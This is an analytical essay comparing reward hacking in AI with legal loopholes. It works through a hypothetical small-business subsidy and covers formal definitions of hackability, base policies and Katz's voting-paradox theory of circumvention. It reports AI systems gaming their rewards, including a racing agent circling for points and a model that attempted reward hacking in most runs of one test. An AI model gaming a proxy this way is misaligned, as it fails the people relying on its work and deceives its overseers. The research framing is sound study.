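# Whether a statute's purpose can serve as the true reward in judging legal loopholes

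## The question, and a small example to test it on

Reward hacking occurs when an artificial intelligence (AI) system scores well on the measure its designers wrote down but does badly at what they wanted. Lawyers have a much older word, loophole, for a course of action that satisfies the text of a law but that people think defeats its point. The two look similar because each term describes behavior that meets a written standard but not the aim behind it.

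Formal work on reward hacking takes the aim as given. Lawyers can't do that so easily, because they have argued for about a century over whether a statute has a purpose before a judge states one. If it doesn't, a judge who condemns a manoeuvre as a loophole is measuring it against a standard she supplied after the fact, and it is unclear what the manoeuvre defeated. How definite a purpose must a statute have before anyone can rightly call something a loophole, and do statutes have purposes that definite? AI researchers face a version of the same problem, because they also need a source for their standard.

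### Proxy rewards and true rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a system, called an agent, by trial and error. A reward function assigns a number to what the agent does, and training shifts the agent towards behaviour that scores higher. The agent's rule for choosing its actions is its policy. A reward function gives every policy an expected score, so it also ranks policies from worse to better.

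Designers can seldom write down exactly what they want, so they reward something easy to count. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the proxy reward, which the agent optimises, from the true reward, by which people mean to judge the results. It calls the pair hackable when some change of policy raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward.

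Their opening example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), in which researchers trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course, and the researchers assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, ran into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but the agent still scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

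The boat is an early, simple case of a problem that persists. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero 2026) lists proxies now in everyday use: user ratings for helpful conversation, benchmark scores for competence, and passing automated tests for working code. Some of the resulting failures are harmless. OpenAI trained a model with a reward meant to bring out a "nerdy" personality, but the reward happened to favour answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, and several versions of ChatGPT came to mention them habitually. Other failures look more like cheating. Rogero cites METR, an independent evaluator, which found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80 per cent of its attempts at tasks in an early version of one test.

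In the boat example, only the proxy was part of the game's software. OpenAI describes finishing the race as the goal "as understood by most humans", so the true reward comes from how people understand boat races. Hardly anyone would dispute that understanding, which is probably why readers don't wonder where the true reward came from.

### Loopholes and the mismatch account

The legal scholar Leo Katz reports in *A Theory of Loopholes* (2010) that people generally explain loopholes in the same way, as a divergence between the text of a law and its purpose. Drafters work under practical limits, so their rules come out overinclusive, covering cases outside the purpose, or underinclusive, missing cases within it. If the purpose of the textbook rule "No vehicles in the park" is quiet, the rule is overinclusive when it keeps out an old army truck that the city wants to mount on a pedestal as a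 war memorial, and underinclusive when it lets in a man with a loudspeaker. A clever lawyer looks for cases where the text and the purpose diverge, and advises the client to use them.

Katz named this explanation the mismatch theory, called the mismatch account here, in *Why What Everybody Thinks About Loopholes Must Be Wrong*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy. He illustrates it with two pieces of routine legal advice. One lawyer has a client who is about to go bankrupt. The law lets bankrupts keep certain essential assets, and some American states are generous about what counts. The lawyer tells the client to move to such a state and put his remaining money into a house and a pension that creditors can't touch. The other lawyer has a client from a brutal dictatorship who is visiting the United States as a tourist and would like to stay. Nobody has persecuted him at home, because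 he has never criticised the government. The lawyer suggests that he start criticising it now so that he qualifies for political asylum.

The bankruptcy case fits the mismatch account well, because "house" is a rough proxy for what a bankrupt person can't do without, and the debtor has exploited that imprecision. The asylum case fits less neatly, because whether the client's lawyer has found a loophole depends on what asylum is for. If it is meant to reward people for dissent they would have voiced anyway, the client is gaming the rule. But if it is meant to shelter anyone who would face persecution on going home, he is now in exactly the danger the law exists for, and how he got there doesn't matter much.

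Katz himself thinks the mismatch account is wrong, and in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Real Reason for Loopholes* he instead compares loopholes to tactical manoeuvres in voting. But the mismatch account is the common view and the one that parallels reward hacking. The statute's text corresponds to the proxy reward, its purpose to the true reward, and a legal actor's course of action to a policy.

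### Three schools

American lawyers have names for three attitudes that bear on whether the purpose in this comparison really exists. *Statutory Interpretation* (Brannon, 2023), a guide written for the US Congress, describes all three.

Legal realism was a movement, strongest in the 1920s and 1930s, that drew on sociology and psychology to study how law works in practice. Realists held that legal materials often leave the result to the judge, and that judges therefore sometimes make law when they claim to discover it.

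Purposivism is the view that judges should read a statute to advance its purpose. A purposivist judge asks what problem the legislature was trying to solve and prefers the reading that helps solve it. She is more willing than her opponents to consult committee reports and other records of how the bill became law.

Textualism is the view that judges should apply the enacted words as a reasonable reader would understand them. Textualists consider a statute's purpose only to the extent that the text makes it evident.

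The two methods of reading conflict in *Arlington Central School District v. Murphy*, a US Supreme Court case that the Congressional Research Service used in an earlier edition of the same guide. A federal statute on the education of children with disabilities let courts award "reasonable attorneys' fees as part of the costs" to parents who won a suit under it. A family that had won wanted the school district to pay for the education expert who had helped them. Justice Alito, writing for the majority, refused because the text provides for attorneys' fees and contains no hint of fees for experts. Justice Breyer dissented. He argued that Congress had said it meant to include experts, and that paying for them served the statute's basic purpose of guaranteeing these children a good public education. He conceded that his reading was linguistically the less natural one.

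Purposivists and textualists both construct what lawyers call an objective intent. Purposivists base it on what a reasonable legislator would have been trying to achieve, and textualists base it on what a reasonable English speaker would convey with the statute's words. Neither camp expects to recover Congress's actual intent about the precise situation in court, which Brannon describes as usually unknowable.

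### A subsidy for small firms

Real statutes bring a great deal of history with them, so an invented one is easier to think with. Suppose that a legislature enacts a single provision: the state shall pay one unit of money per worker to every employer with fewer than 50 workers. For the purposes of the provision, each company counts as a separate employer. A firm has 120 workers in three plants of 40, and as it stands it gets nothing. Its owner can do one of three things:

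- (A) keep the firm whole;
- (B) split it on paper into three companies of 40 workers, all under the same owner;
- (C) sell two of the plants to independent owners, which leaves three firms of 40.

The state pays nothing under A and the same total under B and C, though under C the original owner collects only a third of it. This statute's text can be treated as a reward function without translation, because it already attaches a number to each course of action. Most statutes forbid or permit things, so their text needs some translation first.

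Many people will feel that B is a loophole. To defend the feeling they have to say what the subsidy is for, and the provision contains no statement of aims. Here are three candidates:

- (P1) to help firms that are too small to bear fixed costs, meaning costs such as an accountant or a licence that are much the same for a firm of 10 as for a firm of 200;
- (P2) to spread the ownership of business among more people;
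- (P3) to pay whoever fits the threshold, because that was the bargain struck.

Legislatures do strike bargains, so P3 could be an answer, though it may look like a refusal to give one. Perhaps one party wanted a subsidy for every employer, another wanted none, and 50 workers was the figure they could agree on.

If the purpose is P1, B is a loophole, because three companies under one owner can share one accountant. B is also a loophole under P2, because no ownership has changed hands. Under P3, B is unobjectionable, because the bargain was to pay employers below the threshold and the state is doing that. C clearly serves P2 and is also unobjectionable under P3. C is harder to classify under P1, because each of the three firms now bears its own fixed costs, like the firms the subsidy was meant for, but none of the plants needed the help before the sale.

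### What a statute's purpose might be

Which of the three is the statute's purpose depends partly on what sort of thing a statutory purpose is. In *What is Statutory Purpose?*, Smith (2019) finds no consensus about that among theorists or practitioners. He distinguishes three broad understandings, without claiming that they are the only ones or that they exclude each other.

One account identifies a statute's purpose with actual legislative intent, meaning what the legislature, or some of its members, meant to bring about by enacting it. Smith quotes the Australian legal theorist Jeffrey Goldsworthy, who holds that a purpose is a kind of intention, so strictly speaking only the people who make a statute can have purposes, and the text cannot. A second account says the purpose is whatever a reasonable legislator would have aimed at in enacting the text, knowing the related statutes and the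 accepted principles of interpretation. A third leaves out intentions and identifies the purpose with the statute's role in the wider legal system. Smith thinks each account faces serious difficulties, but he defends a version of the one based on actual intent.

The same provision can have different purposes under these understandings. The members who voted for the small-firm subsidy may have been thinking only of the deal, which is P3. A reasonable legislator who knew only the text and the surrounding law might well have chosen P1 as the most likely reason for favouring employers with few workers. Now suppose that another statute already refunds small firms their fixed costs, and that the tax code favours first-time buyers of a business. The subsidy's role within that system might then be closer to P2.

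Academics sometimes use "intent" for what the legislature actually meant and "purpose" for something more objective, but Brannon notes that American courts generally use the two words interchangeably. In this report, "legislative intent" means only what the actual legislature or its members meant, and "statutory purpose" covers all three understandings.

### Existence, number and knowledge

Doubts about statutory purpose tend to combine three questions that are better considered separately. Does a purpose exist before anyone interprets the statute? Is there only one? Can anyone know what it is?

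Three imaginary histories of the subsidy show how these differ. In the first, every member voted for the subsidy to achieve P1 and said so in a debate, but the only record of the debate later burned. A single purpose existed, but nobody can now prove it. In the second, the bill passed because members who wanted P1 joined with members who wanted P2. Both groups said so publicly, so the subsidy has two known purposes. In the third, the legislature copied the provision from a foreign code without debate, no member had any purpose in mind, and the first judge to hear a case announced that the purpose was P1. If purpose means actual intent, that purpose is constructed, because it didn't exist until the judge stated it. But the copied provision may have had a purpose all along if purpose means the aims of a reasonable legislator.

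These questions are easy to confuse. Henry Hart and Albert Sacks, the mid-century scholars behind much of modern purposivism, told courts to assume that a legislature consists of reasonable people pursuing reasonable purposes reasonably. Smith points out that this may be advice on how to identify a purpose rather than a claim about what a purpose is. A judge could follow the advice while believing that a statute's purpose is what the legislators actually wanted.

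The number of purposes can also exceed the number of factions, because a single legislator can want one thing for the sake of another. Goldsworthy's example, which Smith takes up, is a constitutional rule that fixes judges' salaries. Its makers may want it in order to secure judicial independence, which they want for the sake of impartial decisions, and so on up to justice and human dignity. Similarly, someone who supports the subsidy to cover small firms' fixed costs presumably wants those firms to survive, perhaps because competition keeps prices down. Any of these ends could be called the statute's purpose, and they may lead to different answers about what the owner of the 120-worker firm may do.

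The comparison with reward hacking depends much more on whether a statute has one purpose, several or none than on whether anyone knows its purpose. AI researchers are used to not knowing the true reward, and Skalse and colleagues mention that one common approach is to have the system learn an approximation of it. Even when nobody knows the true reward, there is still a fact about whether the proxy has departed from it. If there is no true reward, the proxy has nothing to depart from, and if there are several that rank A, B and C differently, the same subsidy may be hackable relative to one but not another.

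## What the definitions of reward hacking take as given

Once the purpose of the small-firm subsidy is expressed in numbers, a lawyer can calculate whether the subsidy is hackable. Two published definitions of reward hacking require different calculations. One is met if the proxy and the true reward rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, and the other if a policy does worse than ordinary behaviour. Neither includes a way to find the true reward, so a lawyer who uses them has to supply the statute's purpose.

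### Reversals

Skalse and colleagues define hackability as a relation between two reward functions. Let J₁(π) be the expected score of a policy π under one of them, and J₂(π) its expected score under the other. Relative to a given environment and a given set of policies, the two reward functions are hackable if the set contains two policies, π and π′, such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

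A reversal occurs when switching from policy π to policy π′ raises the score under one reward function and lowers it under the other. Two reward functions are unhackable on a set of policies if the set contains no reversal. A tie is not a reversal, so the two can be unhackable even if one scores two policies equally and the other scores them differently.

Their example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. A reward function gives each room a number, and the robot's score is the sum for the rooms it cleans. Suppose the householder cares equally about all three rooms, so the true reward is (1, 1, 1), but asks only for the attic and the bedroom, so the proxy is (1, 1, 0). This pair is unhackable because the robot can't raise its proxy score by making the house worse, though it may well leave the kitchen dirty. If the householder asks only for the attic,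 the proxy is (1, 0, 0) and the pair is hackable. Switching from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic raises the proxy score from 0 to 1 but lowers the true score from 2 to 1.

Rounding off can be as risky as leaving things out. If the true reward is 1 for the attic, 1.5 for the bedroom and 2 for the kitchen, a proxy that counts rooms is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen, though they are worth only 2.5. The paper's rule of thumb is that omissions are harmless as long as everything left out matters less in total than any single thing left in. People who draft statutes also omit some things and round off others. The subsidy provision, for instance, leaves out who owns a company.

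A hackable pair of reward functions does not always lead to hacking, because the agent may never find the harmful policy. Similarly, a statute can contain a loophole for years before anyone uses it.

### The subsidy in numbers

Under the statute's text, the options of the owner of the 120-worker firm can already be scored by what the state pays, which is 0 for option A and 120 for either B or C. Scores based on the statute's purposes would have to be partly invented.

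Under P1, helping firms too small to bear fixed costs, each unit of money scores +1 if it reaches a firm that bears its own fixed costs and −1 if it reaches one that shares them. Under P2, spreading ownership, the score is the number of independent owners. Under P3, the bare bargain, the score is the payments themselves. The last two rows of the table are averages, which are useful below.

| Course of action | Text | P1 | P2 | P3 |
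| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: keep the firm whole | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B: split it on paper | 120 | −120 | 1 | 120 |
| C: sell two plants | 120 | 120 | 3 | 120 |
| Half A, half C | 60 | 60 | 2 | 60 |
| 90% A, 10% C | 12 | 12 | 1.2 | 12 |

If we first consider only the three pure options, moving from A to B under P1 raises the payment from 0 to 120 and lowers the purpose score from 0 to −120. That is a reversal, so the text and P1 are hackable. Under P3, the text and the purpose are identical, so no reversal is possible.

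Under P2, moving from A to B raises the payment but leaves the number of owners at one, which is a tie. No other pair of pure options gives a reversal either, so the text and P2 are unhackable. Yet B looked like a loophole under P2, because P2 as scored here ignores public money. If each unit spent lowers the score by even a thousandth of an owner, B scores 0.88 and A scores 1, and the reversal appears. Anyone who calls B a loophole under P2 is probably relying on a second aim, that the state shouldn't pay for nothing, which is so ordinary that few people would think to list it among the statute's purposes.

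### Mixtures, and two theorems

A stochastic policy would choose among the owner's three options at random, with fixed probabilities. One owner is unlikely to decide his firm's future that way, but the same arithmetic describes a thousand identical firms with some share taking each option, which is closer to what a legislature has to consider.

If half the firms choose A and half choose C, the average payment is 60 and the average number of owners is 2. If they all choose B instead, the average payment rises to 120 and the average number of owners falls to 1. So the text and P2, which were unhackable on the three pure options, are hackable once mixtures are included.

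This is an instance of a general theorem by Skalse and colleagues. Over the set of all stochastic policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if they are equivalent, meaning they rank all policies in the same order, or at least one is trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same score. (Their abstract mentions only the trivial case.) A text that ranks conduct even slightly differently from its purpose is therefore hackable relative to that purpose, unless one of the two scores all conduct the same.

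The subsidy example shows why. Moving firms from A to B raises payments without changing the number of owners, and moving firms from C to B reduces the number of owners without changing payments, so doing a little of both raises payments and reduces owners. The general proof uses the same idea. Expected scores are linear in how often a policy takes each action, so each reward function divides the space of policies into parallel lines of equal score (or planes, in more dimensions). If the lines of two reward functions cross, moving in some direction raises one score and lowers the other.

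Ruling out unusual mixtures doesn't help much, because the theorem still holds for policies that score close to the best possible and for policies that nearly always do the same thing. If 99 per cent of firms choose B and the rest divide equally between A and C, the average payment is 119.4 and the average number of owners is 1.01. Moving the last 1 per cent to B gives 120 and 1, which is still a reversal, though a small one.

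The result is much more hopeful when the list of policies is finite. For any reward function, the same paper argues, there is another that is unhackable with respect to it but neither trivial nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition that the original proof needed but did not state. The policies' visit counts, which record how often each policy takes each action in each state, must not all lie on one line.

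The result fails for two options because they always lie on one line. If A and B are the only choices, any non-trivial reward function ranks one above the other, so any two such functions either agree completely or reverse each other. The three pure options A, B and C satisfy the condition. This small correction matters for legal cases because they often come down to two courses of action.

The proof also shows how to build the harmless proxy. The method gradually changes the true reward towards its opposite. Two policies must tie before their ranking can reverse, so the method stops at the first tie. Under P1 the scores are (0, −120, 120), and raising B's score until it ties with A gives (0, 0, 120). A legislature could enact this by treating all companies under one owner as a single employer. The new text is cruder than P1, since it pays nothing under both A and B although P1 ranks B lower,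 but none of the three options exploits it.

However, the guarantee covers only the options on the list. Suppose the owner now sells two plants to his cousins, who privately agree to run them from his office and share his accountant. This arrangement earns 120 under the amended text but scores −120 under P1, so the reversal is back. Skalse and colleagues suggest limiting the set of possible policies as one remedy. An AI designer can sometimes do that, but a legislature has much less control over the arrangements lawyers devise.

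### Nothing in the relation marks the true reward

Hackability is symmetric, which the paper that defines it calls counter-intuitive. If a statute's text is hackable relative to its purpose, the purpose is also hackable relative to the text, because swapping the two policies in the definition has the same effect as swapping the two reward functions.

For reward hacking this is a technical nuisance, but for loopholes it matters much more. The reversal between A and B under P1 is an example. One reader will say that an owner who moves from A to B does better under the text but worse under the law's purpose. Another may hold that the enacted payments are what the law is for, and that P1 is somebody's rough guess at them. To that reader, a judge who pushes the owner back from B to A does better under the guess but worse under the law. Both readings fit the same four numbers and satisfy the definition.

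Considering only changes that raise the proxy doesn't break the tie. Skalse and colleagues point out that this gives the same definition, because any reversal can be read as a change that raises the proxy. They also define an asymmetric relation, simplification, in which one reward function values equally some policies that the other ranks differently, but never ranks differently policies that the other values equally. The amended subsidy, (0, 0, 120), is a simplification of P1. But this asymmetry identifies the coarser reward function, which isn't necessarily the proxy. When a detailed statute has a vague purpose, its text is the proxy but draws finer distinctions than the purpose does.

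The mathematics does not determine which reward is the "true" one. In AI research, the term usually refers to what the designer wants. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) treats this reward as unobservable but real, and as the source of people's answers when they compare two pieces of behaviour. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) assumes that a designer with enough time could write down her preferences, and uses probabilities to represent her uncertainty about what she would write. AI designers may not actually have such a reward, but these papers have to assume that one exists in order to estimate it.

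The assumption is harder to apply to a statute. A legislature has many members, and the officials and judges who apply its statutes were usually not among them. If nobody can say whose preferences a statute's purpose represents, more evidence will not necessarily improve an estimate of that purpose.

### Measuring against ordinary behaviour

Nearly every proxy is hackable by the first theorem's standard, so the label is uninformative. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) start from this complaint in *Correlated Proxies* and set two requirements for a better definition.

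A definition of reward hacking should separate reasonable proxies from reward functions that were never proxies for the goal. Training an agent on the exact negative of the true reward will produce terrible results, but this isn't reward hacking because the measure was never a proxy. The definition also needs a threshold, because a system that scores well on the proxy but produces mediocre work has fallen short of the ideal without obviously cheating.

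Both requirements lead to the use of a base policy, which represents some ordinary pattern of behaviour. A reward function counts as a proxy if its scores correlate positively with the true scores across the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. In symbols, with R for the true reward, this is J(π, R) < J(π_base, R).

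In one of their examples, a few self-driving cars help regulate traffic among human drivers. The true reward is the negative of everyone's total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. In normal driving, higher speeds go with shorter commutes, so speed is a fair proxy. But the trained cars learned to block the motorway's on-ramps, which sped up traffic already on the motorway and left drivers on the ramps waiting indefinitely. The true reward fell from about −2,280 under the base policy to about −57,380.

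Laidlaw and colleagues found the same pattern in all five settings they tried, which also included insulin dosing and pandemic restrictions. The proxy correlated with the true reward under ordinary behaviour, but training on the proxy alone drove the true reward below the base policy's. This is good evidence that the definition picks out cases researchers already regard as reward hacking. But Laidlaw and colleagues supplied the true reward for each setting, so their results don't show how to find one.

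Suppose that before the subsidy 90 per cent of owners like this one kept their firms whole and 10 per cent sold plants to independent buyers. These shares are the base policy in the last row of the table. B is among the best courses under the text, so it counts as optimised for the proxy. It is hacking under P1, where it scores −120 against the base policy's 12, and under P2, where it scores 1 against 1.2. Under P3 it scores 120 against 12, so it is not hacking.

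The correlation is 1 in all three cases because the base policy contains only A and C, and all three purposes score C above A, as the text does. Measured in standard deviations from the base policy's average, A scores −0.33 and C scores 3 under every purpose, but B scores −3.67 under P1, −0.33 under P2 and 3 under P3. Studying ordinary conduct would therefore not reveal which purpose the statute has, because the purposes disagree only about B, the manoeuvre that nobody had tried.

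The paper also proves a minimum gain in true reward for policies that stay close to the base policy. The minimum depends on the gain in proxy reward, the strength of the correlation and the distance from the base policy. This guarantee holds only if the policy never does anything the base policy doesn't. It covers an owner who moves from A towards C, for whom any gain in payments brings a matching gain in purpose, but not an owner who chooses B.

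### Where the base policy comes from

If the definition includes a base policy, someone has to supply that too. Marklund and colleagues call it "a free parameter", and point out that a policy can do worse than the base policy without doing harm, because the base policy may be rather good. They also object that a single reference point gives no scale. B falls 132 units short under P1 and a fifth of an owner short under P2, but under the definition both count simply as hacking.

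Their own proposal grades bad outcomes on a scale between the value of leaving the AI system undeployed and the value, usually far lower, of a course of events unconnected with what people want. A robot knocking over a vase is worse than leaving the robot undeployed, but still far above the bottom of the scale. Most loopholes presumably fall in a similar place. Measuring the two ends of the scale still requires a true reward.

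In law, the choice of base policy can determine whether a loophole counts as reward hacking. Suppose paper splits become popular, so that 85 per cent of owners choose A, 5 per cent B and 10 per cent C. The correlation between the text and P1 drops from 1 to about 0.31. If 10 per cent choose B and 10 per cent choose C, the correlation is zero. The text then no longer qualifies as a proxy for P1, so B can't count as hacking once it is this common, however badly it serves small firms.

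A modeller can avoid this result by fixing the base policy at a date before the splits began. Laidlaw and colleagues give a reason for a similar choice when they say that designers usually imagine a range of behaviour and write a reward to suit it. For a statute, the equivalent would be the conduct its drafters had in mind. But identifying that conduct raises a question of legislative intent, and a sceptic who doubts that a legislature has a purpose is unlikely to accept that it has a shared picture of ordinary conduct. Payroll and company records from before the statute would be a safer source, since they describe what owners did and can be used without taking a view on anyone's intentions.

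### A ranking of two courses is enough

Both definitions mention a complete true reward, one that scores every policy, but judging a single manoeuvre requires much less. We can find that B reverses A if we know only that the text rewards B more than A and that the purpose ranks B below A. The size of the gap and all other courses of action are irrelevant. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls this kind of standard ordinal, meaning that it depends on the order of policies and not on the distances between them.

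C is a good test because its score under P1 was always doubtful. Someone who thinks the plants never needed the money could score C at 0 or −120 instead of 120. B would still earn more than A under the text and serve P1 less well. A judge could be sure of that without knowing how to judge genuine sales.

The definition that uses a base policy takes more as given. If C scores −120 under P1, the correlation under the base policy of 90 per cent A and 10 per cent C is −1, and the text is not a proxy. If C scores 0, the purpose score doesn't vary across ordinary behaviour, so the correlation is undefined. Comparing B with an average can also require knowing how large the scores are, as well as their order. Someone who thinks that paper splits do small firms a little good, and so ranks B between A and C, needs to know whether "a little" is more or less than the base policy's average of 12.

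Pairwise rankings are also the easiest judgments for people to give. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore built a method that uses them to repair faulty rewards. People compare behaviour from an agent trained on the proxy with behaviour from a reference policy and say which is better, and the method learns a correction to the proxy from their answers. Where the proxy has ranked a pair in the wrong order, the method tends to lower the score of the worse behaviour rather than raise the score of the better one.

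For the subsidy, this would mean showing A and B to legislators and cutting the payment for B if they preferred A. They would never have to say what the subsidy was for. The learning method assumes that a single underlying reward produces the answers, with some noise, but the data are only comparisons.

A comparator is still necessary, meaning the course of action against which the manoeuvre looks bad. Under P2, B ties with A but loses to a mixture of A and C, so the verdict depends on what the owner would otherwise have done. A reason to attribute the ranking to the statute is also necessary. A judge could rank A above B because she dislikes paper companies, and the definitions give no way to distinguish her ranking from the law's, since any ranking satisfies them.

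### When several purposes are admissible

A purpose is admissible here if a competent interpreter could defend it as the statute's own. None of the papers above applies its definition to cases where several candidates have equal claims to be the true reward, so the following test is this report's own extension of those definitions for the legal comparison.

When a statute's text favours a manoeuvre over a comparator, the two can be compared again under each admissible purpose. The manoeuvre may rank lower under all of those purposes, some of them or none.

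| Comparison | P1 | P2 | P3 | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B against A | below | tie | above | some |
| B against 90% A, 10% C | below | below | above | some |
| C against A | above | above | above | none |

Manoeuvre C is a loophole if it fails under all three purposes and is not one if it passes under all three, so in either case nobody has to decide which purpose is the right one. Doubt about the statute's purpose matters only when C fails under some purposes and passes under others, because the verdict then depends on which purpose is chosen.

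The result depends on which purposes are listed. Without P3, B falls below ordinary behaviour under every remaining purpose, so it is a loophole by the strictest version of the test. If P3 stays, no manoeuvre that gains under the text can be a loophole under all purposes, because P3 ranks conduct exactly as the text does. A lawyer defending B therefore only needs to show that the subsidy may have been a bare bargain.

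The closest parallel in AI research is a method for training systems when the true reward is uncertain. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) consider every reward function that, under a reference policy, has a given correlation with the proxy and a fixed average and spread. They train the agent to do as well as possible under whichever of these functions is worst for it. In five test environments, their agents had better worst-case results than agents trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' earlier method.

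The three purposes, put on a common scale as above, would all belong to such a set. The worst score is −0.33 for A, −3.67 for B and 3 for C, so an owner who wanted to be safe under every purpose would choose C and sell the plants.

But the method is a rule for acting safely, and it would be harsh as a rule for judging other people. Where the reference policy never acts, the correlation puts no limit on how low a candidate reward can be, as Liu and colleagues note, so every novel course of action has an unboundedly bad worst case, whether it is a sham or an honest new way of doing business. They also assume that one member of the set is the true reward and that the agent doesn't know which. The legal test doesn't require this, and "some" may be the final answer even for a judge who knows everything about the statute.

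The test's usefulness depends on which purposes count as admissible. If interpreters may propose any purpose they like, someone can always invent one that ranks B below A and another that ranks it above, so the test returns "some" for every disputed manoeuvre. If no purpose is admissible, "all" and "none" are both true because neither has an exception, and the test gives no verdict. An interpreter can call B a loophole without choosing a purpose for the statute only if the list of admissible purposes has at least one entry and excludes every purpose that would excuse B.

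## Defining a loophole without appeal to purpose

Leo Katz avoids the problem of choosing among purposes by explaining loopholes without mentioning purpose. In *A Theory of Loopholes*, he argues that most loopholes arise because a law combines several criteria, and a clever person can manipulate that combination much as they could manipulate a vote. On his account, these loopholes have nothing to do with rules that cover too much or too little. His book *Why the Law Is So Perverse* (2011) sets out the theory at length.

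Katz begins with circumvention outside the law, where he thinks the mismatch account makes no sense. In a post on The Volokh Conspiracy he describes Jesuit advice for evading the ban on duelling. You tell your opponent where and when you will be walking, and when he turns up ready to fight, you are only defending yourself. If this trick exploited a gap between text and purpose, the devout would have to believe that God drafted his commandments carelessly, and they don't. Katz adds that people who dislike lying will often mislead instead, though no legislature drafted the rule against deception.

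A defender of the mismatch account can reply that an outsider sees a loophole in the duel because he assumes the commandment is meant to prevent bloodshed, while a believer who thinks God meant exactly what he said sees no gap between rule and purpose, and so no loophole. Another of Katz's examples is weaker because it fits the mismatch account. In the early 1980s Poles protested by strolling along the main promenade during the official news broadcast with their hats on backwards, and the government didn't know how to respond. Its aim was obvious, but its rules didn't mention hats. The only puzzle is why a dictatorship didn't punish them anyway.

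### A vote that runs in a circle

Katz's theory depends on a fact about voting. *Legal Loopholes and Voting Paradoxes* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2018) explains it with an example from Katz's book. Professors at a law school keep marking exams late, and somebody proposes a fine of €100 a day. The faculty splits into three equal blocs.

| Bloc | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
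| Radicals | €1,000 | €100 | no fine |
| Moderates | €100 | no fine | €1,000 |
| Conservatives | no fine | €1,000 | €100 |

Any two blocs make a majority. Radicals and Moderates prefer €100 to no fine, Radicals and Conservatives prefer €1,000 to €100, and Moderates and Conservatives prefer no fine to €1,000. This is a majority cycle, in which each option loses to another by two to one even though every professor has a consistent ranking.

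The worst procrastinator on the faculty notices this and moves to raise the proposed fine to €1,000. The amendment passes, and the faculty then rejects the €1,000 fine. Two thirds of the professors preferred a €100 fine to none, but they never got to vote on that choice. Katz says in The Volokh Conspiracy that such killer amendments often succeed in real legislatures, though his best-known example, the addition of sex discrimination to the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, is controversial and didn't sink the bill.

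A killer amendment is a form of agenda manipulation, which means controlling the result by choosing the options and the order of votes. In the faculty's case, whichever option is left out of the first vote wins. If the faculty had first compared no fine with €1,000, no fine would have won and then lost to €100. If it had first compared €100 with no fine, €100 would have won and then lost to €1,000.

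A better voting system can't solve the problem entirely. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with at least two voters and three options, no method of turning individual rankings into a group ranking meets all of these conditions:

- it works for every combination of individual rankings;
- the group ranking is transitive, so if x is above y and y is above z, then x is above z;
- if everybody ranks x above y, so does the group;
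- the group's ranking of x and y depends only on how individuals rank x and y, a condition known as independence of irrelevant alternatives;
- no single voter's ranking always prevails.

Majority voting does not guarantee a transitive result. A system in which voters give points according to rank does, but it violates independence because a third option can change the points and reverse the order of the other two.

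### Self-defence as a vote between principles

Katz extends his argument from voting to law by treating criteria as voters. Someone choosing a car ranks the options by price, safety and looks, then has to combine the three rankings into one, as an election combines ballots. Legal doctrines also combine criteria, so Katz expects the same trouble in law.

The clearest of his legal examples is contrived self-defence, which Levmore, in *Public Choice and Law's Either/Or Inclination*, sets out in a review of the book. Charles wants to kill an enemy without going to prison, and he lives where the law requires people to retreat from an attack if they safely can. Two principles bear on his case. One is that punishment should not be disproportionate, and the attacker doesn't deserve to die. The other is that people may do what it takes to stop someone from violating their rights. The manoeuvre then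 goes as follows:

1. If the enemy attacks and there is no way out, Charles can kill or die. The rights principle prevails, and the law permits either.
2. If Charles can also escape, the principle against disproportionate punishment prevails. The law still permits him to stand there and die, but not to kill.
3. The legal standing of killing compared with dying therefore depends on whether there is an escape route, even if Charles would never use it. This violates independence of irrelevant alternatives.
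4. Charles arranges for the attack to happen in a dead end.

The principles correspond to the voters, the courses of action to the motions, and Charles to the procrastinator who arranged the votes. Katz calls the analogy exact, but the procrastinator added an option, while Charles removes one. Philosophical Disquisitions notes that criteria, unlike voters, often carry different weights and can't vote tactically, though it doesn't think this damages the argument much. Huang (2013), a law professor who wrote his doctorate under Arrow, complains that the book never states precisely how loopholes follow from Arrow's theorem.

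### Katz and Sandroni's model

Katz later worked out the mathematics with the economist Alvaro Sandroni. The formal model appears in Katz and Sandroni (2022), in *Circumvention of Law and the Hidden Logic Behind it*, a draft that Katz and Sandroni published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* the following year. An issue, I, is the set of options that somebody actually has. A legal system, L, selects the legal options, L(I), from every possible issue, and there is always at least one. For Charles it gives these verdicts:

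| Options available | Legal options |
| --- | --- |
| kill, die | kill, die |
| die, escape | die, escape |
| kill, escape | escape |
| kill, die, escape | die, escape |

A person manipulates the law by contraction if they make an illegal option legal by removing other options, while at least one previously legal option remains available. Charles does this by removing the option to escape, and dying, which was legal before, is still possible. They manipulate the law by expansion if they make an illegal option legal by adding options. Neither method requires lying or breaking the law.

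Their first theorem restates a 1971 result by the economist Amartya Sen. Nobody can manipulate a legal system by either method if and only if some function u assigns each option a number such that the legal options in each issue are exactly those with the highest number available. No such function fits the table, because the first two rows require u(kill) = u(die) and u(die) = u(escape), but the third requires u(escape) > u(kill).

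AI researchers would call the function u a reward function. By the theorem, then, a legal system is safe from these manoeuvres exactly when it requires people to maximise one fixed reward.

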